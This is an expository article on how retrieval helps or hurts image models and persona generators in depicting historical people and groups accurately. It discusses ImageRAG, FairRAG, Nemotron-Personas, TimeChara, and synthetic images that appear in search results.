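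The check on the draft is the weak point for historical subjects. In one failure, the prompt asked for "a photo of a love in the mist", meaning the flower, and OmniGen drew a couple in the mist. The vision-language model accepted the draft because it matched the words. A draft of a treaty signing with the right number of men in the right sort of coats would probably pass too, even if none of them looked like the actual signers. The check compares the picture with the prompt, which doesn't describe their faces. A system that needs likenesses should therefore search for portraits whenever the prompt names someone, even if the draft passes the check.

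Shalev-Arkushin and colleagues also noticed that the models mostly ignore a reference unrelated to the prompt, such as a picture of a bird for a prompt about a dog. This helps when a search returns something irrelevant, but less when the result is closely related but wrong. A portrait of the wrong diplomat is still a relevant picture of a diplomat, so the model is less likely to ignore it.

### Retrieving patch by patch

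In *AR-RAG*, Qi, Xu and colleagues (2025) retrieved pieces of pictures rather than whole ones. They used Janus-Pro, a model that generates a picture as a sequence of small patches, much as a language model generates a sentence word by word. They cut about 13.6 million pictures into patches and indexed each patch by the patches around it.

Before Janus-Pro generates the next patch, the system looks at the neighboring patches it has already drawn. It finds stored patches with similar surroundings and makes the model more likely to choose something like them:

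probability used = (1 − *λ*) × (model's probability) + *λ* × (retrieved probability)

The retrieved probability is higher for patches whose surroundings match more closely. Suppose *λ*, the weight on the retrieved probability, is 0.2. If the model gives a patch a probability of 0.10 and the retrieved patches give it 0.60, the combined probability is (0.8 × 0.10) + (0.2 × 0.60), or 0.20. A second version uses extra trained layers to adjust the retrieved patches to their surroundings before blending them in.

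Patch retrieval doesn't look up documented facts about a real person, because it searches using the surrounding patches and never the subject's name. Given a half-drawn jaw, it can find a plausible next piece, but that piece could come from anyone. It might improve hands and sleeves in a historical scene, but it can't be used to establish who was there.

### When whole pictures lower the score

Qi and colleagues also compared their method with systems that retrieve whole pictures, and some of those scored below the same generator without retrieval. The comparison used GenEval, which tests whether a picture has the right objects, colors, numbers and positions, and DPG-Bench, which uses long, detailed prompts. One of the whole-picture systems, RA-CM3, is an earlier method that they rebuilt on Janus-Pro because no public version existed.

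| System | GenEval (maximum 1) | DPG-Bench (maximum 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Janus-Pro | 0.71 | 77.3 |
| + whole pictures (RA-CM3) | 0.65 | 73.8 |
| + patches, no training | 0.72 | 77.9 |
| + patches, with training | 0.78 | 79.4 |
| SDXL | 0.55 | 74.7 |
| + whole pictures (ImageRAG) | 0.24 | 19.8 |

They attribute the drops to the way a whole-picture system chooses its references once, before drawing, and keeps them throughout. The generator copies unrequested details from the reference. Given a reference of an apple on a tree, ImageRAG also drew the branches. It also leaves out requested things that the reference lacks. When asked for a white dog and a blue potted plant, it drew only the dog.

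This explanation is plausible, but ImageRAG's score is suspiciously low. On GenEval's two-object prompts, SDXL succeeded 74 percent of the time by itself and 6 percent with ImageRAG. ImageRAG is supposed to keep a draft that already matches the prompt, so it should have kept most of those correct pictures. Either the vision-language model rejected nearly all of them, or the test used references even when the draft was fine.

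The benchmarks also don't suit retrieval well. A generator doesn't need to look up a couch or an umbrella, and blind search also lowered scores on easy prompts in the experiments by Wang and colleagues. RA-CM3 did make Janus-Pro's output more similar overall to a reference collection of pictures, lowering a standard distance measure from 14.3 to 12.4. So retrieving whole pictures can improve the general look of an image while making it follow the prompt less well.

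For images of a historical group, leaving out parts of the prompt is the more worrying failure. If the prompt describes six negotiators and the reference is a portrait of one of them in his study, the generator may draw fewer than six people or use the study as the setting for the talks. Cropping the portrait to the face would at least remove the study.

### A few faces for a whole group

Even a generator that follows its references perfectly can get a group wrong if it has too few references. Thirty-nine delegates signed the United States Constitution. If a system attaches portraits of only four, the generator has to produce the other 35 faces without references, and they may look related to those four. If the system can only use references for four people at a time, it would need at least ten rounds of generation or editing to include a reference for every signer, and each round could change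 the faces from earlier rounds.

A small set of references can misrepresent a population. If a system picks four photographs at random of workers from the workforce that was 10 percent women, the chance that all four show men is 0.9⁴, or about 66 percent. If they do, and a publisher uses the same four for 40 pictures, all 40 are likely to show only men. If the system instead chose four new photographs for each picture, about 26 of the 40 pictures would still have only men in their references, but about 10 percent of all the photographs used would show women.

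A group photograph avoids some of this, since it shows faces, clothes and composition together, but it only shows the people who were there that day. It's often safer to treat a picture as evidence of one thing. If a photograph of a nurse is used to show the uniform, the system can crop out her face so that the nurses in the generated ward don't all look like her.

### Choosing photographs for diversity or for accuracy

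*FairRAG* (Shrestha, Zou and colleagues, 2024) used photographs of people for a different purpose, to make pictures of present-day occupations more diverse. It used a database of 330,777 photographs with visible faces and an unmodified Stable Diffusion 2.1 as the generator.

For the prompt "Photo of a doctor", FairRAG adds "with any age, gender, skin tone" to the search query and retrieves the 250 closest photographs. It selects 20 of them, one for each picture it will generate. A small trained layer converts each selected photograph into a single token, the unit in which the model reads text. FairRAG adds this token to the end of the prompt, after the words "with age, gender and skin tone of:".

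The selection favors rare groups. Each photograph carries predicted labels for age, gender and skin tone, and the system gives every combination *g* that appears among the candidates a weight:

weight of *g* = 1 / (sum over the three attributes of *m* / *n*)

Here *m* is how many of the combinations share *g*'s value for an attribute, and *n* is how many values the attribute can take. Suppose the candidates contain ten combinations, eight male and two female. A male combination whose age group appears four times and whose skin tone appears five times has a weight of 1 / (8/2 + 4/6 + 5/10), or 0.19. A female combination whose age group and skin tone each appear once has a weight of 1 / (2/2 + 1/6 + 1/10), or 0.79, so the system is about four times as likely to choose it as the male one.

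Shrestha and colleagues tested 80 occupations. Their diversity score is normalized entropy, which is 0 if everyone belongs to one group and 1 if every group has an equal share:

| Method | Age, gender and skin tone combined | Gender | Skin tone |
|---|---|---|---|
| No retrieval | 0.188 | 0.273 | 0.224 |
| A description such as "55-year old, dark-skinned, female" in the prompt | 0.341 | 0.766 | 0.334 |
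| Most similar photographs | 0.374 | 0.582 | 0.439 |
| FairRAG | 0.438 | 0.800 | 0.416 |
| The photographs FairRAG selected | 0.478 | 0.902 | 0.526 |

The combined scores look low partly because there are 120 possible combinations and only 20 pictures per prompt. Even if all 20 pictures showed different combinations, the score would be ln 20 / ln 120, or about 0.63.

Simply using the most similar photographs doubled the combined score. This contradicts the claim in the paper's introduction that such retrieval doesn't improve fairness because the database is biased too. The database evidently had more variety than the generator's own defaults. FairRAG still scored 0.420 without balanced selection, so its further gain came from the search query and the added instruction as well as from balanced selection.

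FairRAG's method could also be used to match a documented composition rather than to increase diversity. For a batch of 20 pictures of the workforce that was 10 percent women, it would select photographs of two women and 18 men, and for an all-male delegation it would select only men. If the selection rule ignores the historical record, FairRAG works like a written instruction to add diversity, and could make the same mistakes about the Founding Fathers.

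A version built for accuracy would have two problems that Shrestha and colleagues didn't need to solve. First, their generated people were less varied than the reference photographs, with a gender diversity score of 0.800 compared with 0.902, so the model partly reverted to its defaults. A documented minority of 10 percent could shrink or disappear in the same way. Second, the photographs come from modern collections, and a reference can transfer its context along with the person's age and skin tone. A historical version would need pictures from the right period, and there may be few of them for the groups that generators get wrong.

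A written description in the prompt may often be enough. An explicit description came close to FairRAG on gender and did much better than plain retrieval. If the record gives only the number of women present, a system can put that number in the prompt and use reference pictures only for faces and clothes.

### What commercial image models can retrieve

Google's documentation lists no exception to its ban on image searches for people, even for those who died centuries ago. Ordinary web search can't supply reference pictures of them either, because Google doesn't pass any pictures it finds to the image model.

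Text search can still supply a good deal. For the Anglo-Siamese Treaty of 1909, it could add the two signers' ages, 50 and 44, and perhaps a description of what they wore. A developer would have to find their portraits elsewhere, such as in a museum's online collection.

Image search could help with the rest of the scene, such as the building or the furniture. Uniforms are harder, since most photographs of a uniform show someone wearing it. Developers can also upload pictures of objects, such as a hat, a sword or a desk, alongside the portraits. Google allows up to six objects and three examples of a style in Nano Banana Pro, and up to ten objects in Nano Banana 2.

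The search tool also returns its sources, which makes errors easier to find. With web search, Google returns the top three web sources used for the picture. With image search, it returns the queries and the address of each source page, and the developer must show users a link to that page. An editor could follow the link and find, for example, that the "1909" embassy is a building from 1935.

OpenAI added search to its image generator in April 2026. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026), a "thinking mode" can use live web search data while deciding what to draw. This doesn't make clear whether the image model receives retrieved portraits or only facts in text. The Decoder reported that this mode could make up to eight consistent images from one prompt, but only for ChatGPT Plus, Pro and Business users. Consistency is useful for showing one named person in several scenes,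 but it could be a drawback for depicting a population, because eight pictures with the same faces show no more of the population's variety than one picture does.

ChatGPT Images 2.5 mainly improves on the earlier version in editing. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (8 September 2026) describes a model that keeps more of a picture's details when a user changes its setting, style or composition. That should help someone who starts with a real portrait and wants to move the sitter into a documented scene. ByteDance's Seedream 4.0 (2025) also accepts several pictures with a prompt, so a developer could give it portraits in the same way.

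### Limits on using a likeness

Companies restrict these features because people can misuse the faces a system retrieves. Chen, Hu and colleagues warned in 2022 that models like theirs could produce realistic pictures of specific people in misleading situations, and gave this as a reason for caution about releasing their code.

The restrictions can apply when a picture is retrieved, uploaded or generated. Google's image search blocks retrieval. If a developer uploads a portrait instead, Google makes the developer responsible for having the rights to it and forbids pictures that deceive or harass. A product can also block generated images of identifiable people, as Gemini did in 2024.

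The law mostly affects what people do with the finished picture, and it depends on how long ago the subject died. California, for example, gives a famous person's heirs control over many commercial uses of the likeness for 70 years after death. This doesn't restrict pictures of George Washington, whose portraits are also long out of copyright. But a nurse photographed in 1968 may still be alive, and the photographer may still own the rights to the picture. Shalev-Arkushin and colleagues suggest restricting the retrieval database to pictures with suitable licenses. This would reduce coverage of recent history, since a system might find a photograph of the right person and still be unable to use it.

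## Looking up a group before describing it in words

A picture of eight workers has to show a specific number of women, but a writer can state that about one worker in ten was a woman, give the year of that figure, name the census it came from and add that the census probably missed people who worked at home. The writer can also mention a small minority that a picture of so few people might leave out. If no source describes the group, the writer can say so.

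These advantages mostly disappear once the text has characters. Each character needs a sex, an age and a job, so the system has to pick individuals from a population again. Text also specifies facts that a picture leaves vague, such as whether someone is married or what she studied, so it can be wrong in more ways.

### Sampling people from census tables

A persona is a short written profile of an invented person. Developers use large sets of personas to train and test language models, and some researchers use them in place of survey respondents. A language model that invents personas on its own tends to repeat itself. NVIDIA's *Designing Nemotron-Personas* warns that 10,000 customer queries written this way will come from the same handful of imagined people.

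The alternative is to draw the demographic facts from census tables with ordinary code, then have the language model write a profile to fit them. This works only if the tables show which facts go together. Suppose a port town has 1,000 workers, and the census gives one table for sex (500 men and 500 women) and another for jobs (200 dock workers, 100 nurses and 700 others). A program that draws sex from the first table and job from the second would produce, on average, the numbers on the right (the town is invented):

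| Job | Real men | Real women | Generated men | Generated women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dock worker | 190 | 10 | 100 | 100 |
| Nurse | 10 | 90 | 50 | 50 |
| Other | 300 | 400 | 350 | 350 |
| Total | 500 | 500 | 500 | 500 |

The generated town has the right numbers of women and dock workers, but half of its dock workers are women, compared with 5 percent in the real town. The total variation distance between the two towns is 0.18, so 180 of the 1,000 personas would need a different combination of sex and job to match the real town.

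The program needs the joint distribution, which gives the share of people with each combination of attributes. It can then draw a person's sex first and a job from the figures for that sex:

P(sex, job) = P(sex) × P(job | sex)

Here 2 percent of women and 38 percent of men work on the docks, and the generated town comes out right.

Each added attribute makes this harder. Two sexes, six age groups and 560 occupations give 6,720 combinations, before education or place of residence. Published tables rarely cover every combination, so a system has to treat some attributes as independent once others are fixed. For example, it might treat a woman's job as independent of her age. If half the town's women are over 40 but all 90 female nurses are younger, the system will make about 45 of those nurses over 40. Its tables for sex by age and sex by job would still match the census.

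### How NVIDIA builds its personas

The best documented system of this kind is Nemotron-Personas. By August 2026 it had ten regional datasets in 15 language or script editions, according to Greco, Mulepati and colleagues (2026), in *NeMo Data Designer*. The American edition has a million records, covers adults only and includes more than 560 occupations. NVIDIA builds each record in four stages:

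1. A program draws five personality scores, with an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, and turns each into a phrase such as "generally reserved".
2. It draws the demographic facts from a probabilistic graphical model, which specifies which attributes depend directly on which others. NVIDIA's example of what independent draws could produce is a three-year-old surgeon who has been married for 30 years.
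3. A language model receives all this and writes the person's cultural background, skills, ambitions and hobbies.
4. A second call to a language model turns the result into short descriptions of the person at work, at the doctor's, on holiday and so on.

Greco and colleagues say that a language model alone failed to reproduce even the age distribution of the United States, though they give no figures. Their graphical model contains only "selected" joint distributions. For example, the extended American edition of NVIDIA's *Nemotron Personas (en_US)* (2025) assumes that occupation doesn't depend on zip code once education, age and sex are known. A fishing port and an inland suburb with the same mix of those traits would therefore get the same share of fishermen.

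### Independent checks

Two independent studies compared the Korean edition with official statistics. *Marginal Alignment Does Not Guarantee Joint-Distribution Fidelity* (Bae, 2026) found that the separate totals for sex, age and province matched closely, with a total variation distance of only 0.0006 for sex. NVIDIA's documentation for this edition states that sex, income, education and field of study each influence occupation independently, with no interactions, so Bae also checked the combinations that this assumption might distort.

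The women's share of several types of job was well off:

| Type of job | Women in the personas | Women in official statistics |
|---|---|---|
| Managers | 39.5% | 18.8% |
| Craft workers | 24.9% | 11.1% |
| Machine operators | 29.3% | 9.7% |
| Clerical workers | 40.9% | 52.8% |
| Elementary (unskilled) jobs | 42.7% | 51.4% |

Sex is linked to occupation in these personas, but much less strongly than in Korea. Bae measured the link with Cramér's V, which runs from 0 for no association to 1 for a perfect one. It was 0.209 in the personas and 0.362 in the official data, a ratio of 0.58, and Bae counted any ratio below 0.7 as a failure. When Bae reviewed the coding of the job titles by hand, the ratio rose to between 0.71 and 0.73, which passes. Whether the personas pass therefore depends on how one sorts 2,120 job titles into nine types, but the link is weaker than in the official data either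 way.

The personas were less accurate on military service. Korean men have to serve, and Bae estimates that 26 to 29 percent of those aged 19 to 22 are on active duty at any time. Only 1.13 percent of male personas aged 19 to 25 were on active duty. The age ranges differ, but even if nobody aged 23 to 25 served, the real figure for the wider range would be about 15 percent. The personas also have a higher rate for men in their early thirties than for the younger men, when it should be lower.

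The personas' jobs also didn't match their fields of study the way real graduates' jobs do. In the official survey, which covers recent graduates, 83 percent of those with education degrees had professional jobs, compared with 40 percent of the personas with that degree. The gap grew slightly when Bae compared only personas aged 23 to 26, so the survey's focus on recent graduates doesn't explain it.

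Bae's briefer check of the American edition found that women's share of construction laborers was 46.5 percentage points too high, or 12.5 times the census figure. These figures imply that about half of the generated laborers are women, compared with 4 percent of real ones. The port town's program would produce the same result. This is hard to reconcile with the documentation for the extended American edition, which says occupation depends on sex. The two editions may differ, or some job titles may not correspond to the census categories, and only NVIDIA could determine which.

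The personas match the population more closely on combinations of traits that NVIDIA modeled together. In *Diagnosing the Demographic Distributions of LLM-Based Synthetic Persona Data*, Song and Hong (2026) divided the Korean personas into 204 cells by sex, age group and province. The total variation distance from the April 2026 population register was 1.81 percentage points, so the share of any subgroup made up of these cells differed from the register by at most that much. The distance from the 2024 census of Korean nationals was 0.56 points.

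The register and the census count different people, so neither number is the "true" error. The register includes Koreans living abroad, for instance. The population also changes over time. Between January 2025 and April 2026, the register changed by more than twice the smallest distance Song and Hong found between it and the personas. Song and Hong want providers to disclose the date and population definition of the statistics they use. These details matter even more for a historical population, since a census taken just before a war can be a poor guide to the same town three years later.

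### Correcting the mix afterwards

If the personas already exist, a user can give each one a weight:

weight = real share of the cell / generated share of the cell

In the port town, each female dock worker would get a weight of 10/100, or 0.1, and each male one 1.9. Korean election pollsters use this method and also raking, which adjusts the weights until the separate totals match. Song and Hong tried both on the Korean personas. Raking to the separate totals for sex and job would leave the port town's sample unchanged, because those totals are already right. The user needs the joint table to repair the sample, and anyone who has that table could have sampled from it directly.

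Checks on the finished text can also undo good sampling. Greco and colleagues warn that filtering out poor records may remove rare cases, and that sampling from preset distributions doesn't guarantee a match with a real population. Suppose the port town's personas start out correct, but a model judge rejects half of the female dock workers as implausible. Women's share of the dock workers falls from 5 percent to 2.6 percent, and reading the remaining personas one at a time wouldn't reveal the change.

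The Nemotron editions describe present-day adults, so they can't supply the workers of a port in 1911. NVIDIA has released SDG-PGMs, the software that builds the graphical models, and a developer could give it historical tables. Where individual census returns survive, a program could draw whole records from them, which preserves the combinations of traits without assuming that any traits are independent.

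### Speaking as someone from the past

A different problem arises when a chatbot speaks as a historical person, because it has information the person lacked. A nurse writing home in 1915 can't know when the war will end, but the language model can give the date, and most of the documents a search would find include it.

*TimeChara* (Ahn, Lee and colleagues, 2024) is an early test of this. It uses 14 characters from four series of novels, including *Harry Potter*, and fixes each character at a moment in the story. Some questions are about events that haven't happened yet. For example, a first-year Harry is asked who his wife is. Other questions are about past events where the character may or may not have been present. GPT-4 Turbo judged the answers using notes on what each character should know.

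The researchers compared several ways of answering 600 of the questions. Plain retrieval searched the whole series, while retrieval with a cutoff returned only events from before the character's moment. In a further method, the model first worked out which book and chapter a question referred to. If that scene was still in the future, the prompt gained an explicit warning not to answer. A similar check covered scenes the character had missed. These are the percentages of acceptable answers with GPT-4 Turbo:

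| Method | Future events | Scenes the character missed | Scenes the character saw | Other past facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No retrieval | 46.5 | 75.0 | 90.0 | 59.0 |
| Plain retrieval | 33.5 | 81.0 | 91.0 | 72.0 |
| Retrieval with a cutoff | 50.0 | 79.0 | 92.0 | 72.0 |
| Time and presence checks | 92.5 | 90.0 | 90.0 | 67.5 |
| Checks and cutoff retrieval | 93.0 | 89.0 | 88.0 | 74.5 |

Plain retrieval helped with past events but hurt with future ones, because it gave the model passages about things the character couldn't know. The cutoff removed that harm but scored only 3.5 points above no retrieval, which is within the margin of error. The model had already learned the novels in training, so it could still draw on the later chapters when the search excluded them. Every version also instructed the model not to mention future events, but that evidently wasn't enough.

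Settling the date in a separate step before writing the answer is what worked, much as Fact-Augmented Intervention settles the historical question before writing the image prompt. GPT-4o also improved, from 46.0 percent on future events without retrieval to 95.5 percent with the checks and the cutoff. Errors in the checks occasionally made characters deny knowing about scenes they had seen.

These models are now old, and novels are easier than history in one respect, since a chapter number puts every event in order.

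### True at the time, or known at the time

A system that filters historical facts by date needs more than one date for each fact. Britain and France agreed in May 1916 on how to divide the Ottoman lands between them, but the Sykes-Picot agreement stayed secret until the Bolsheviks published it in November 1917. If the system filters by when events happened, it could have a merchant in Damascus discuss the agreement in the summer of 1916, while it was still secret. If it filters by when documents were published, it would exclude a diary written in 1916 that a grandchild published in 1980.

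Which retrieved facts a text can use depends on who is speaking. A narrator describing a field hospital in 1916 can use a payroll that historians found last year, because it records who worked there at the time, but a nurse in the same story can use only what she could have seen, heard or read. *Staying In Character* (2026) makes this distinction for role-playing systems, where a retrieved fact has to be relevant and also something the character could know.

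Newer systems attach times to the material they retrieve. *DREAM* (2026) stores a character's experiences as a graph of events, linked by order and cause, and limits retrieval by time. *Cognitively-Inspired Episodic Memory Architectures for Accurate and Efficient Character AI* (2025) converts biographies and letters of people such as Vincent van Gogh into memories with dates, places and relationships. Letters are useful for historical people because they show what the writer knew on a particular day.

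*CHARM* (2026) tests characters from history and fiction in two stages. The first checks whether the model recognizes that a historical character shouldn't know a modern concept. The second checks whether the model stays within that limit when it gets a concrete question that involves the concept but doesn't mention the limit. The second stage is closer to ordinary use, since people rarely begin a chat with a historical character by asking what the character shouldn't know.

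*The Living Library* (2026) describes a system for the Theodore Roosevelt Presidential Library that answers questions about modern topics by finding a parallel in the archive, rather than refusing them. When asked about social media, it finds passages on Roosevelt's use of the presidency as a "bully pulpit" and answers in his voice without naming any later technology. The passages are real, but the system chooses the parallel, and a visitor could easily mistake the answer for Roosevelt's own view of social media.

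### Stories about a group

Speaking in character can also conflict with describing a group accurately. In *Time Machine Experiments* (2026), people who questioned a "1930-AI" often asked about the rights and standing of women, racial minorities, sexual minorities and immigrants. A faithful speaker from 1930 might repeat a common belief about such a group that the census of that year contradicts. The system then needs to look up both what people believed and who was there, and a narrator or an editor's note can tell the reader in a sentence which is which.

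None of these studies tests whether looking up a group's composition makes a story about the group more accurate. The persona studies compare finished datasets with official tables, and the role-play studies test what one character knows. Wan and colleagues measured how looking up a group's composition affects pictures, not stories.

Such a test wouldn't be hard to run. Researchers could ask for 100 stories with the retrieved figure and 100 without it, each about four workers in a workforce that was 10 percent women. If the characters were drawn at random from that workforce, each set of 100 stories would include about 40 women, and usually between 28 and 52. The researchers should score any stated share separately from the characters, because a story can correctly report that one worker in ten was a woman and still give every speaking part to a man.

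## How errors in the sources reach the result

In May 1869 the Central Pacific and Union Pacific railroads met at Promontory Summit, Utah, completing a railroad across the American West. Andrew Russell's famous photograph of the celebration shows a crowd of men around two locomotives. Chinese workers are almost impossible to find in it, although most of the Central Pacific's construction workers were Chinese.

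Suppose someone asks for a picture of the men who built the Central Pacific, and the system looks them up. A genuine photograph could lead it to the wrong answer like this:

1. The source is a web page about the ceremony, with the photograph and the names of the railroad officials. Everything on it is true.
2. The search returns this page because the photograph is so well known, even though the request was about the workforce.
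3. A language model summarizes the page as "The workers were white men."
4. The prompt asks for "a crew of white railroad workers, 1869, historically accurate".
5. The image model follows the prompt and draws an all-white crew.

The lookup may have made this picture worse, since an image model working from stored knowledge might have included Chinese workers. The error is also harder to spot in the prompt than on the web page, because the prompt leaves out the fact that the page is about a ceremony.

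*Google Lens's AI overviews shared misleading information about images*, by the British fact-checking organisation Full Fact, describes tests of Google's tool for searching with a picture, which can put a generated summary above the results. In four examples, the summary repeated false claims that people had posted with the picture. Google told Full Fact that the visual search had found posts pairing the picture with false information, which then informed the summary.

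### What the published figures predict

Published results for ORIG, the system that searches the web in several rounds, cover more than one stage of this chain. When Gemini-2.5-Flash-Image generated the images, the search found 74.7 percent of the facts in the annotators' references. The images were right on 81.8 percent of the test questions when the generator received evidence chosen by people, and on 34.6 percent when it received a plain prompt.

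Suppose that each question depends on one fact and that the stages are independent. When the search finds the fact, the picture should do as well as with the human-chosen evidence, and otherwise it should do as well as with a plain prompt:

expected accuracy = 0.747 × 0.818 + 0.253 × 0.346 = 0.699

That is about 70 percent, but the observed accuracy was 51.4 percent.

Part of the gap may arise because retrieval accuracy is measured per fact and picture accuracy per true-or-false question, and one question can require several facts. For example, judging whether one robot should be taller than another requires both heights. If every question needed three facts, and the search found each independently, it would find all three only 42 percent of the time (0.747³), and expected accuracy would be about 54 percent. Explaining the whole gap this way would require about 3.5 facts per question, which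 seems like a lot for questions about color or size.

The facts that the search misses may also be ones the image model doesn't know. But even if the model got every question about those facts wrong, the formula would still give 61 percent, so this overlap explains less than half of the gap.

The quality of the evidence probably matters too. The retrieval score measures whether the right facts appear somewhere in the results, but doesn't penalize wrong or irrelevant material next to them. *Open Multimodal Retrieval-Augmented Factual Image Generation* defines the score on the raw search results, so it doesn't drop when ORIG loses facts while filtering and summarizing them. The human-chosen evidence has neither problem, and it suits the test unusually well because the annotators wrote the questions from it.

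The same calculation works for two earlier open-source search agents, OpenManus and OmniSearch, and for ORIG limited to one round after its initial quick search:

| System | Facts found | Expected picture accuracy | Observed | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OmniSearch | 60.8% | 63.3% | 43.3% | 20.0 |
| OpenManus | 63.4% | 64.5% | 44.4% | 20.1 |
| ORIG, one round | 70.6% | 67.9% | 50.3% | 17.6 |
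| ORIG | 74.7% | 69.9% | 51.4% | 18.5 |

The gap is similar in every row, which suggests a common cause, such as the units or the unusually clean human-chosen evidence, rather than a fault specific to ORIG. Finding more facts is still associated with better pictures. ORIG found 11.3 points more of the facts than OpenManus, and its pictures scored 7.0 points higher, slightly more than the 5.3 points the formula predicts.

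Even a perfect search would leave rendering errors, where the image model has the right evidence but draws something else. With the human-chosen evidence, Gemini's pictures still failed about one in five of the questions on number, position, interaction and background, which matter a lot in a picture of a group.

The calculation leaves out errors in the sources, because the benchmark treats its annotators' references as true. Suppose one in ten of the facts found is wrong in the source, and each of these produces a wrong detail. Expected accuracy then falls from 70 to 64 percent, but the measured score wouldn't fall if the answer key came from the same source.

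### True statements that produce wrong pictures

The error in the railroad example is treating a group as absent because the source doesn't mention it. One remedy is to record each group as present, absent or not stated. DoFaiR's scoring has no "not stated" value and counts any group missing from an entry's list as absent. If the Wikipedia passages for an event left out its Chinese workers, a picture that correctly showed them would lose points.

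Summaries can also describe a whole group as if everyone in it belonged to the majority. By the end of the American Civil War, about 179,000 Black men had served in the Union Army, roughly a tenth of its soldiers. A language model can easily shorten "Union soldiers were mostly white" to "white Union soldiers" when it writes the prompt.

Putting one Black soldier in every group of ten would be wrong too, because the army segregated its regiments. Most pictures of a company in camp should show only white soldiers, and some should show Black soldiers with mostly white officers. The system has to look up the regiment, since the army-wide share doesn't describe any particular camp.

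Paintings are unreliable evidence of a person's appearance when the artist never saw the subject. No portrait of Christopher Columbus from his lifetime is known. The most familiar portrait, attributed to Sebastiano del Piombo, bears the date 1519, thirteen years after Columbus died. An image search will return many copies and variations that show a similar face, and a generator could use several of them to produce a consistent likeness even though nobody knows what he looked like.

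A program can catch many such cases by comparing the picture's date with the subject's date of death. It should label the picture instead of discarding it, because a later artist may have copied a lost portrait made from life.

Other errors come from translating old categories into modern ones. Ottoman officials counted the people of Salonica, now Thessaloniki in Greece, by religious community. Around 1900 the city had Jewish, Muslim and Orthodox Christian communities, of which the Jewish one was the largest. These figures can't be correctly converted into FairFace's race categories, which include "white" and "Middle Eastern".

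A language model asked for the city's racial makeup would probably still give one. It is safer to keep the original categories in the prompt and add any details from the sources about each community's clothing.

### When scholars disagree

In 1878 Hjalmar Stolpe excavated a Viking grave at Birka, in Sweden, that contained weapons and two horses. Scholars long assumed the dead person was a man, until a DNA study in 2017 found that the skeleton was female. They still disagree about whether the weapons mean she fought or only that she had high status. Anyone who makes a picture of her alive has to decide whether to show her as a fighter.

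A system can show a dispute only if it keeps the competing claims separate, each with its source and date. ORIG's filter makes this harder because it favors whichever view the search finds first.

The system could reasonably generate two pictures of the woman, one as an armed fighter and one as a high-status woman whose family buried her with weapons, and label each as an interpretation. It could also draw the grave as Stolpe found it, which both sides can accept. If there is room for only one picture of her in life, the caption could read: "The skeleton is female. Scholars disagree about whether she was a warrior."

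If one historian estimates that women made up 5 percent of a workforce and another estimates 25 percent, a prompt based on the average of 15 percent matches neither estimate. For a large batch, the system could instead make one set of pictures for each estimate.

The model should also check that a dispute between sources is current. A web page from 2005 that calls the person in the Birka grave a man is out of date, and counting it as one side of a debate would make the skeleton's sex look more uncertain than it is.

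### Synthetic pictures in search results

An image search can also return a picture that another generator made. In September 2023, Google's first result for "tank man", the unidentified protester who faced a column of tanks in Beijing in 1989, was a generated selfie of him in front of a tank. Google removed it from that spot after 404 Media published *First Google Search Result for Tiananmen Square Tank Man Is AI-Generated Selfie*. According to PetaPixel's *AI Image of Tiananmen Square’s Tank Man Rises to the Top* (2023), generated imitations had topped the results for the painters Edward Hopper and Johannes Vermeer earlier that year.

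In another case, Google's top picture for the Hawaiian singer Israel Kamakawiwoʻole was AI-generated. Digital Trends' *Fake AI images are showing up in Google search* traced it to a Reddit forum for images made with the generator Midjourney. PetaPixel's *Google Search for Singer Israel Kamakawiwoʻole Returns AI Images* (2023) noted that the pictures from that series showed him with a guitar, although he was known for playing the ukulele. 404 Media's *Google Serves AI Slop as Top Result* describes a search for Hieronymus Bosch that put a generated version of *The Garden of Earthly Delights* ahead of images of the real painting.

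These individual searches don't establish how common the problem is, but a lookup system could easily pass such an error on. If it used one of those pictures of Kamakawiwoʻole as a reference, its own picture might show a guitar too, and anyone who posted it would add another wrong picture to the web. Even a small share of synthetic pictures matters when a system uses several references. If 5 percent of the pictures it retrieves are synthetic, a set of four has about a 19 percent chance of including at least one.

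People can't reliably filter out AI-generated images by eye. Das reports in *People spot AI-generated images from recent models 54% of the time*, an analysis for the research organisation Epoch AI, that American adults identified pictures from early Midjourney models about 71 percent of the time. For models released since 2025, the figure was 54 percent, close to chance.

In a separate experiment, *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, Pavão (2025) asked 165 people to tell real photographs from Midjourney pictures, using 120 images chosen to be difficult. Their average accuracy was also 54 percent and improved little over repeated attempts. Microsoft's *How good are humans at detecting AI-generated images?* collected about 287,000 judgements and found somewhat higher accuracy, at 62 percent. Its participants did best on portraits and struggled with landscapes, so a reviewer might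 be more likely to miss a synthetic street than a synthetic face.

A filter with 54 percent accuracy is close to useless. Suppose that 5 percent of a set of pictures are synthetic, and that a reviewer correctly identifies 54 percent of the real pictures and 54 percent of the synthetic ones. The reviewer throws out 46 percent of the real pictures, and 4.3 percent of the pictures that remain are still synthetic.

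Chatbots also make serious mistakes when checking claims. From February 2026, Full Fact routinely asked three Gemini models, ChatGPT and Grok about claims it was checking, just before publishing its articles. In the first five months it identified 39 major errors. Most of the models misidentified as real a generated picture of a broken Ryanair cabin window, and several made the same mistake with a generated picture of Earth purportedly from the Artemis II moon mission.

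Publishing the correct answer helped in some cases. All the models that had been wrong about the Ryanair picture answered correctly after Full Fact's article appeared. But two Gemini models still called the Artemis picture real. Gemini 3.1 Pro also made the opposite error when it labelled genuine footage of a 2020 market fire as AI-generated. A lookup system that made this mistake would reject a real historical photograph.

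Full Fact doesn't report an error rate, so the 39 errors are evidence that the problem exists, but not of how often it occurs. Google objected that Full Fact had used out-of-date models through a developer channel, and said that the Gemini website consistently debunked the same claims. OpenAI objected that the test didn't reflect the ordinary ChatGPT experience, and that some prompts had contained links to social media posts instead of the pictures. These are fair objections to conclusions about ordinary users, but they matter less for lookup systems, whose developers often use the same kind of channel and may keep an older model for months.

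Other tests found similar weaknesses. OECD's *AI Chatbots Fail to Detect AI-Generated Videos, Enabling Misinformation Spread* (2026) summarizes a test by NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, in which ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok failed to identify 78 to 95 percent of unwatermarked videos from OpenAI's Sora as AI-generated. For Columbia Journalism Review's *Why AI models are bad at verifying photos*, the Tow Center asked seven chatbots whether ten press photographs were real and where and when they were taken, and concluded that such tools often answer these questions incorrectly.

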